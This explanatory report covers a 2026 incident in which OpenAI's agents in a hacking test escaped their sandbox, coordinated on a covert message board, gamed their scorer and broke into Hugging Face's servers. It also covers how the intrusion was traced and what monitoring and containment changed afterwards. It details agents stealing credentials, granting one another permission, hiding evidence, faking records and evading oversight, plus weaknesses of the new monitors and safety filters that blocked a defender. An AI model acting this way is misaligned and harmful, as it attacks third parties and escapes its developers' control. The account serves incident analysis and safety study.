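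The successor revived the project by appointing recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Early on 11 July, one recruit sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, after a dozen or more agents had offered the recruit suggestions or files.

Other experiments were more destructive. Some agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If that failed, they would almost certainly fail their task too. One volunteer got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent urged the second to keep its promise, arguing that the second had already seen its flag improperly and so had no score to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". In a separate experiment, an agent tried to force its own environment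 to restart and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning on the board against repeating the test.

Many of the agents that volunteered for these experiments had less to lose than it might seem, or believed they did. Some had little time left, and others wrongly thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

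Agents also shared discoveries that were of no clear use to themselves, which the little effort needed to share does not fully explain. METR and Redwood saw no sign that agents were free-riding by using other agents' work while contributing only to their own tasks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the investigation, compares this to functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for every other agent that reasons the same way. If nearly all the agents are copies of one model, each can expect the others to make the same choice it does about whether to share or free-ride.

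A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate and it did so out of habit. Researchers could test this by telling agents that the others on the board run on unrelated models. Agents should then share less if they cooperate because they expect copies of themselves to do the same, but share as much as before if they cooperate out of habit.

### How the group turned to Hugging Face

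The agents had only a minor interest in Hugging Face at first. The founder had started a search for credentials on 9 July, and the next morning an agent found some and immediately posted them. For the rest of that day, a few agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, with limited success, while most agents on the board worked on other ways to get past the scorer.

More agents joined in once an attack had worked. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to return data that should have been private. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it. A third gave up its own project, alerted the others on the board and created a place to organise the work. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and by the afternoon about 60% of all messages and files concerned the attack.

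METR and Redwood base the 90% figure on 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Few of these agents stayed out of the attack, though some may have joined only briefly. Of all the agents that used the board at any point, about 58% took part. The 90% figure is not an estimate of how likely an average OpenAI agent would be to join such an attack, because most agents on the board had got there by looking for ways to cheat.

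Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The others apparently joined after seeing what was happening on the board.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs but do not know what it was. Activity on the board dropped sharply, but a later group found the board and began signing messages as earlier agents had. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to the repository by using material that earlier agents had left there.

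### Agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's machines and said, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI says some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, but does not describe what they did. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators counted the refusals. More than 90% of the 533 agents joined the attack, so at most 53 stayed out, whether on principle or for some other reason.

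An agent that refused one step could still take part in the rest of the attack. The agent that vetoed manipulating a dataset's owner by email appears, from its name on the board, to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first got private data out of a server.

Deferring to another agent stopped the email, but in another case it led an agent to proceed. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. In both cases, an agent let another agent decide what it was allowed to do, although OpenAI had not authorized either of the deciding agents to give permission.

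An agent that walked away also did little to stop the attack. Hundreds of others could continue without it.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR and Redwood believe the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The tripwires are the clearest example, because another agent had to read the report after the agent that set the tripwire had stopped. The group also built easier versions of many target programs, tracked when agents' environments restarted, and developed ways to fake parts of the agents' own records.

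The investigators did not test how difficult each achievement would have been for one agent, and could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was distraction. By 13 July the group had not found a general way past the scorer. Individual agents made the main breakthroughs against Hugging Face. One found the credentials and the first way to extract data, and another was the first to run commands on a server. A single agent might therefore have started the break-in, but the board let hundreds of others use each discovery within hours and try different ways to extend it.

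A fairer comparison would give one agent as much computing power as the whole group used. That would help separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of making more attempts.

### Two readings of the collaboration

OpenAI attributes the collaboration to behaviour that its models learned in training and then used in the wrong setting. The models had learned that working with other agents was useful when they had the official tool, and training had also rewarded some agents that improvised ways to communicate without it. OpenAI reports that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during one training run that contributed to the internal model, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

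This evidence supports the claim that training strengthened the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour began with the official tool, because OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without the tool. The experiments with Claude Fable 5.1 show that a model can communicate this way without OpenAI's particular training, though other developers may also train their models to collaborate. METR and Redwood say people have also reported improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. OpenAI called the whole incident an outlier, but the communication between agents does not look unusual on its own.

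Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, considers the incident a major warning about where AI is heading. Part of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". She points out that the typical reward hack known six months earlier involved a single agent changing a test or reading an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped. She feels this is more than halfway from those hacks to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In August she thought agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside such a company within six months. She also fears that a future group of agents would hide from people as well as from a scorer, and that there might then be no clear warning.

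Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, and one large jump does not show how large the next will be. The July agents often got in one another's way, made little effort to deceive people, and slowed down when their coordinators stopped. But her concern does not depend on the exact fraction, because agents that OpenAI had tried to separate formed a working group within hours and took on a target that none of them had been assigned.

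The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". They differ more over how far better training can solve the problem. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help in cases like the six-minute deadline. This may help less with agents that need no instructions, and three-quarters of the agents sampled at the attack's busiest hour mentioned no assignment. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the investigation, concluded more broadly that there are still no good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of AI agents are doing and what they want.

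## What the agents did inside Hugging Face's systems

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but Hugging Face could not see their message board. Its July timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), follows what looked like a single intruder. Hugging Face's accompanying animated replay counts 17,613 recovered actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

Those times span about four and a half days, but the agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face, looking for a base and for credentials. They ran their first command on one of the company's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out about 46 hours later.

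### Getting out and finding a way in, 8 to 10 July

OpenAI brought its rebuilt package repository online early on 6 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and opened a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project. OpenAI says they got out through a different, previously unknown flaw in the repository. On 9 July an agent took over the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it. The agent then went through the repository instead.

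At first the agents could fetch web pages but not fill in forms or send data, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September study by staff of the startup Parse and researchers from AI safety groups. The agents got round this limit by combining free public web tools.

On 9 July the agents also took control of a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, so that they could work from a computer outside OpenAI. They used it as a base for the rest of the attack. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines differ on when this happened. OpenAI says the agents ran their first command there at 08:30 and gained full administrator rights at 11:34. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the July reconstruction, puts the first administrator commands at 04:01.

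At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the site. Each let its holder publish material there under a real user's name. The agent posted the credentials on the message board, but few other agents used them at first, and Hugging Face recovered only 1,135 actions from that day.

### From one server to several clusters, 11 July

Hugging Face processes the datasets people upload on servers it calls workers. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Three minutes later, a worker processed it and returned some of the worker's private settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04, those credentials were on the message board.

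At this point the agents could only read what the worker returned. Eleven and a half hours later, at 16:07, they used a second flaw in the same processing system to run their own command on a worker. Within two hours they were running commands on several workers, and during the evening they collected keys to Hugging Face's private code, its internal network and its staff messaging system.

According to noze, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several of the company's clusters (groups of machines that software manages as one) at 22:43, six and a half hours after the first command. The credential belonged to a shared account that someone had mistakenly given the highest level of rights.

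OpenAI's description is more cautious and gives a longer time, saying the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters "in under 13 hours". It says an agent obtained the credential shortly before midnight and used it only to list what a cluster contained. Early on 12 July, other agents showed that they could also make changes, by starting programs with control over the underlying machines in connected clusters. The 13 hours presumably run to that point.

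### Copying data and code, 12 and 13 July

The main coordinators stopped early on 12 July, but the agents that were still active took some of the most valuable material. Later that day, one of them downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, and a copy had reached OpenAI's test environment by 17:28.

Late that evening, agents connected the Modal customer's program to Hugging Face's internal network, which put 181 devices within reach, according to noze. At 00:50 on 13 July they used this connection to download four private code repositories. They also edited a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change its code, which set off the company's automated tests. Hugging Face then cut the intruder's network access, and the last recovered action came at 14:14.

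The number of actions per day follows this sequence:

| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox, setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Searching for information and credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Entering the workers, spreading to clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials, copying data |
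| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying code, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on the Modal customer's program, so the count leaves out anything the agents did by another route.

### How much they reached

OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 production workers and gained full control of at least one of the machines running them. Working from Hugging Face's reconstruction, noze reports that the agents spread a self-restarting program across eleven machines.

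The agents saw little customer content, given how much access they had. According to the summary quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches on the dataset server. This fits the narrow motive that METR and Redwood found, since the agents had no use for most of what Hugging Face stores.

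The credentials were potentially more serious. By the afternoon of 12 July, agents held passwords or keys for Hugging Face's production databases, cloud accounts, private code and messaging system, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services. OpenAI says they accessed the messaging system but does not describe what they did there, while Swarm traces reports that they searched the company's Slack for information about their evaluation. It also reports that an agent labelled a collection of credentials and server resources "LOOT", and that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive.

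The agents often could not send stolen files straight back to their sandboxes, so they left them in public datasets and on other websites, sometimes encrypted, for one another to collect. Parse's staff and their colleagues decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data, including Hugging Face credentials, from links that were still online in September, over two months after the attack. Hugging Face had not known about this set of links, but it confirmed that the pieces matched its own evidence and that it had revoked the credentials in July. Before then, anyone who found and decoded the pieces could have used the credentials too.

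### What Hugging Face did not find

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or published software packages. This matters to far more people than the theft does, because developers download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers. An intruder who altered a popular model could have reached many of those developers.

The agents came closest to this on 13 July, with the draft code change. They therefore had write access to the company's code, but OpenAI says the proposal was closed and its separate copy of the code deleted before any of the change reached the main code or a live system. noze describes the proposal as a way to probe the automated tests.

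Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such findings. A company can show that it shipped no altered package even though an intruder was able to alter its code. The same caution applies to noze's statement that network records rule out bulk copying, because it concerns only one internal database. But OpenAI's timeline lists "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud storage on 13 July, including the full history of one code repository.

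The finding on published software is stronger than the findings on what the agents read. Hugging Face could compare each package with a digital fingerprint of what it should contain, but reading a file leaves a trace only if a log records it. Swarm traces reports that the agents tried to delete evidence of their work, but Hugging Face could check the logs it recovered from the agents' base against its own platform's logs.

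The agents seem to have been careful about some kinds of damage. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the reconstruction, as saying that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was run as a simulation, which reports what a command would do without carrying it out. His statement covers only those commands, and the agents did make real changes elsewhere, such as starting their own programs on Hugging Face's machines.

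### Other companies and their users

OpenAI counted four accounts on other services, of which the relay and the storage account helped the agents most. The company said it had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services.

The relay was apparently the Modal customer's program, which ran CyberGym. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the program open for anyone on the internet to run code there. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced his statement. The agents went further than the customer had intended by taking full control of the program's container, the closed environment it ran in.

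The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". An agent found the login in a public archive of pasted text at 18:14 on 9 July, and agents were uploading material 45 minutes later. The service is probably Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, because OpenAI describes agents uploading such packages to Organization 1 and Swarm traces reports that the packages went to Docker Hub.

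OpenAI's count of four excludes the 14 Hugging Face users whose credentials an agent found on 10 July. It also excludes services the agents used without breaking into an account, such as a link-shortening site where they created almost a million links.

OpenAI's agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts before July. On 26 May, agents in a separate research run found six exposed credentials and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

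### OpenAI's own systems

The agents got at least as far into OpenAI's research systems as into Hugging Face's. They first gained administrator rights over the package repository on 26 June and kept control of it until the outage on 4 July. On 9 July an agent replaced a trusted piece of software in the rebuilt repository with its own version, trying to get the program it was supposed to attack to run it. OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no sign that any system had run the substitute. By 08:46 on 13 July, agents had administrator rights over the rebuilt repository as well.

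The most serious breach of OpenAI's systems came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face expelled the intruder. Some agents used a recently published flaw in Linux to break out of their container and take control of the machine running it. In a separate run, agents on a third model regained administrator rights over the repository. Agents then gained control of a cluster and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet.

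OpenAI says that these actions did not affect customer data or its products and did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. They show that the agents could break into two differently built sets of systems. At 17:34 that day, one agent solved its assigned challenge, apparently in the intended way. OpenAI's staff began shutting down the tests three minutes later.

### What was new and what was ordinary

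The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security training organisation's threat-monitoring service, called the techniques "mundane" in its commentary *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. It said experienced defenders have often seen intruders combine leaked credentials with unknown flaws. The novelty, in its view, was that an AI system had done this without supervision, and that nobody had told it to attack anyone to achieve its goal.

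Sorting the main steps by the weakness involved gives a mixed picture.

| What the agents gained | Weakness they used | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the internet | Flaw in the package repository | Previously unknown |
| A base outside OpenAI | Customer's program left open to anyone | Ordinary |
| Hugging Face users' accounts | Credentials exposed in public | Ordinary |
| A worker's private settings | Flaw in dataset processing | Previously unknown |
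| Commands on a worker | Second flaw in dataset processing | Previously unknown |
| Control of clusters | Shared account with excess privileges | Ordinary |
| Private code | Keys readable from compromised systems | Ordinary |

The agents used unknown flaws to get through the two main barriers, OpenAI's sandbox and the outer layer of Hugging Face's servers. Ordinary mistakes then let them go much further. noze argues that the mistakenly privileged account mattered more than all the unknown flaws together. That is fair as a description of the damage, but without those flaws the agents would have had no server from which to steal the account's credential.

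"Mundane" also understates the agents' skill at finding flaws. OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws that the agents exploited in the package repository alone between June and July. Before the August reports, SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it. METR and Redwood have since read the agents' transcripts, and Swarm traces found independent evidence on the open internet. The SANS commentary also noted that the strongest models solved only about 10% to 20% of tasks on tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI later reported solving far more ExploitGym tasks, though its models did not always use the intended route.

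Some security specialists see even less novelty in the incident. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames OpenAI for putting hostile code in a sandbox with a shared, internet-connected service, a mistake that security engineers have known about for decades. This criticism explains why the agents got out, but it does not show that what they did afterwards was routine. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, who said on 22 July that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable hacking tools could escape this kind of sandbox and break into most networks. Ptacek spoke before OpenAI had disclosed most of the flaws. His claim could be tested by putting an older model in a copy of the same environment. If he is right, the incident is less important as evidence about the newest models than as evidence of how many people could already stage such an attack.

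According to Willison, Hugging Face accepted that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses, and identified speed as the main difference. It said that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". An AI attacker can try more routes, replace failed ones sooner and leave far more evidence to sort through. Most of the recovered actions failed, according to Fortune, but the agents could keep trying.

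Ten people could have matched the agents' pace. On 11 July, the busiest day, the recovered actions averaged just over five a minute, or about one command per person every two minutes. But the team would have had to keep this up for 24 hours while reading every result and sharing whatever worked. Hugging Face also gives an attacker with that much patience an unusually large number of places to look for a flaw. Martin Alderson, a commentator whom Willison quotes, points out that the company offers many services that run strangers' code and models.

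## How the intrusion was noticed, traced and stopped

Hugging Face expelled the intruder on 13 July without knowing who had sent it. OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own, although its staff had come across the agents' message board in May and again in June.

### Warnings at OpenAI, May to July

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents had reached the internet against the rules. Both problems were central to the July attack. OpenAI's technical report does not name the team or describe what it did next, but the board stayed open and agents kept finding ways to get online.

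The timing mattered because OpenAI was about to train a new model in the same environment. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training to 11 June, based on the company's Black Hat talk. The new model was "highly persistent" and could read the notes earlier models had left, so it was apparently the internal research model that later led the attack. OpenAI had 16 days to close the board before this model could learn from it.

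On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something inside the research environment was scanning the network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the package repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

The responders had found the cause but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI has not explained their advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so traffic that would look alarming elsewhere may have looked normal in this test. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the repository the evening before. On 29 June, agents began running their own commands on the repository, which gave them lasting control. Stopping the test two days earlier might have prevented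 this, though agents in other tests could read the same board and might have carried on.

The outage of 4 July led responders to investigate further, and on 5 July they found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account and added software that could run commands. They took the repository offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the repository's maker, the same day.

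This would have been a quick and fairly thorough response to an outside attacker, but the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. A patch that can shut out an intruder who depends on one flaw does much less against thousands of agents that still have impossible tasks, can still reach the same service and have learned to keep looking. The rebuilt repository blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents were online again by 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after testing resumed.

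According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The information had not reached the people who needed it, and better detection would not have solved that problem.

OpenAI's two August documents judge these failures differently. OpenAI says in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it says that they "should have". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report leaves out the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. This omission matters especially for 27 June, when the on-call staff may have followed a rule, lacked the authority to stop a test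 or thought the activity harmless. Each of these would need a different remedy.

How OpenAI classified the problem probably contributed. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of running updates, that it first understood the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security issue. It later came to see the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models were using methods their developers did not intend. The response of 5 July fits the earlier view, since staff repaired the software but did not address the agents' behaviour.

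### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise in its security signals. The company says in its notice of 16 July that this system raised the alarm after linking several signals.

The alarm did not stop the attack quickly. The agents were on Hugging Face's servers for 46 hours, from a Saturday afternoon to a Monday. According to Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk, they went from one server to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face listed among its fixes alerts that reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that a serious signal went unanswered for part of the weekend, though the company does not say so.

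Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its rules on what can run on its clusters. To work out what the intruder had done, the company used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

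Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It has not published a comparison with human analysts, but the claim is easy to believe. At one minute per event, a person would need more than 280 hours, or about seven working weeks. Analysts would normally use search tools and skip most events, but they would risk missing the few that mattered.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, which it does not name. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

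Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, sees this as strong evidence that restrictions on commercial models are hurting defenders. He argues that attackers can use open-weight models that appear to have no such restrictions, and can probably retrain a model to remove any that exist. Defenders who rely on commercial models must work within them. Willison adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his post about the incident. He thinks rules intended to make people safer may be doing the opposite.

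The incident only partly supports his argument. OpenAI's agents were unrestricted because the company had switched off its filters for a test, which ordinary customers cannot do. When Wang and colleagues left the default filters on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every attempt at ExploitGym. Filters like the ones that obstructed Hugging Face would probably have stopped the attack before it began. Removing them for everyone would have saved Hugging Face some time but also helped any attacker with an account.

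Better filters would not fully solve the problem, because a defender asking what a command did and an attacker asking why it failed may send a model the same text. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

How much the filters protect people depends on what attackers can use instead. If the best open-weight model is nearly as good as the best commercial one, a determined attacker can switch with little loss, but a defender who hasn't prepared to switch loses time during an emergency. If the open-weight model is much worse, the filters keep much more capability away from attackers. Hugging Face could switch more easily than most because it hosts open-weight models as its business and had the hardware to run one.

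Providers can also check who is making a request. By 21 July, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved security teams, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. The programme helps most if a company joins before an attack. Approved teams' keys also become a new target, because an intruder who steals one might be able to use that team's permissions. The agents inside Hugging Face had collected dozens of keys to other companies' services.

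Approval would not have removed Hugging Face's concern about sending live credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines, and to test it before an incident. A company could use the commercial model for most work and its own for the most sensitive logs.

### How OpenAI discovered its own role

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of access rights connected with the package repository. The alert did not point to Hugging Face. The agents continued while staff investigated, and did much of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems during that time. They read 956 secrets from those systems at 14:43, took control of a machine in the research cluster at 15:59, and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half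 hours after the alert.

In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 parts of the repository that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They searched the outside account where the agents had been storing files and found Hugging Face credentials there. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same storage account. These additional matches made it much less likely that two intruders had found the same leak, a possibility that matching credentials alone would have left open.

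Until then, each company had held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had traces of the attacker's infrastructure but had not publicly identified its owner. The agents' records were at OpenAI, which had not looked for an attack on anyone else. OpenAI had enquired with Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, but that contact had not led the companies to connect their evidence.

The table shows how long each step took, counting from the first command the agents ran on a Hugging Face server.

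| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Time since first command |
|---|---|---|
| First command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | – |
| Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut access | 13 July, 14:14 | 1 day 22 hours |
| Hugging Face publishes its notice | 16 July | About 5 days |
| OpenAI's alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 1 hour |
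| OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 20 July | About 9 days |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | About 10 days |

OpenAI took about nine days to recognise what its agents had done. The attack on Hugging Face was over for the last seven of those days, so a faster investigation on 19 July would have come too late. OpenAI would have had to act by 11 July to protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face limited the damage because it had its own detection and a team to respond. Forlini points out that the next such attack could hit a bank or a hospital, and some organisations would be much less able to stop it themselves.

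Luck also helped OpenAI recognize its role. The alert of 19 July came from new activity inside the company, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face identified the repository's address.

Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and removed the repository from the research environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version from the same family. The company apparently lacked a complete, current list of which models were running and where.

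### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies cover containment, monitoring, training and incident response.

OpenAI's new containment rules are based on the assumption that agents will sometimes break through a barrier. High-risk code must run inside virtual machines, which isolate it more strongly from the host computer. OpenAI also requires two independent network barriers, one around each sandbox and another around the wider cluster. High-risk tests may not reach the internet, even indirectly, though some can use a controlled cache of web content. The company is isolating or replacing shared services, and it uses its own models to search for ways out. These measures address the basic weakness in July, which was the reliance on a single shared service.

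They also slowed OpenAI's research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was partly because of the incident and partly because OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The third model, which regained control of the repository on 19 July, came from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages.

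Before the incident, OpenAI monitored chains of thought in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include a hacking test run in a supposedly closed environment.

In the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These read the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training and testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

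The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages safety, security and research staff. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Staff now need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June they apparently assumed the opposite, and the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. If the new rule had applied to the security alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

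Agents that share what they find can still do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, Hugging Face credentials reached the message board 29 minutes after an agent uploaded the malicious dataset. A system that first noticed the upload and then took the full hour would have been too late to prevent that theft. But it could have stopped the agents long before they ran their first command on a server, which took them another 11 hours.

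In training, OpenAI is using more graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which ExploitGym does not. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions on long tasks, even after they find exposed credentials or meet persuasive agents. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a training run because of a model's behaviour.

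The changes to incident response most directly address the failures of May, June and July. OpenAI is specifying which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Reportable behaviour includes unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it, and the leaders who decided what to do in July should have known about it.

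### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the attack

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first obtained private data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July.

The agents had first reached the internet on 8 July, and by then had also rebuilt their message board and taken over a customer's program on Modal. A monitor that caught the first internet connection would have given OpenAI more than three days to respond. The evidence would also have been clear, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating, stolen credentials and acting outside their permissions.

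The claim still benefits from hindsight. When OpenAI searched its old records, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested the system partly on the same incident it had used to improve it. A fairer test would use incidents that the developers had not seen.

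The claim that the system would have caught this attack does not show how often it would also have stopped harmless tests. Agents in ExploitGym are assigned to attack software, so a monitor has to distinguish authorised from unauthorised hacking. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 alerts to clear, each within half an hour. They would then have to stop a lot of legitimate work or start treating alerts as routine.

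Paging staff might not have stopped the intrusion either. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and knew which test was responsible and that agents were using a message board, but they let the test continue. They could have done the same after an alert on 9 July. The new monitoring could have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had also had the new rule on pausing and staff willing to apply it during an expensive test.

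### What OpenAI has done since August

OpenAI says it has carried out many of the measures. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it had introduced stricter isolation and monitored the complete records of the model's work, including its reasoning. The model also had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it.

OpenAI has published one result on training, from a test informed by the incident. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. In its announcement of the new model, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

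That is a large improvement, but a model that never fails in testing may still fail in use. A model with no failures in 100 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, or 600 failures among 20,000 agents. After 1,000 clean attempts, the rate could still be about 0.3%, or 60 agents. In July, one agent with working credentials was enough to start the attack. OpenAI also states that Sol ran without production safeguards in the comparison but does not say whether GPT-6 Astra did, and the company had already found that the production setup alone could greatly reduce such behaviour.

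OpenAI has acknowledged some of these limits. On 9 September it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation, to say that an absence of failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. It also pointed to evidence that the model can sometimes recognise a test, and so might behave better in tests than elsewhere.

A real failure in September was a better test of the monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

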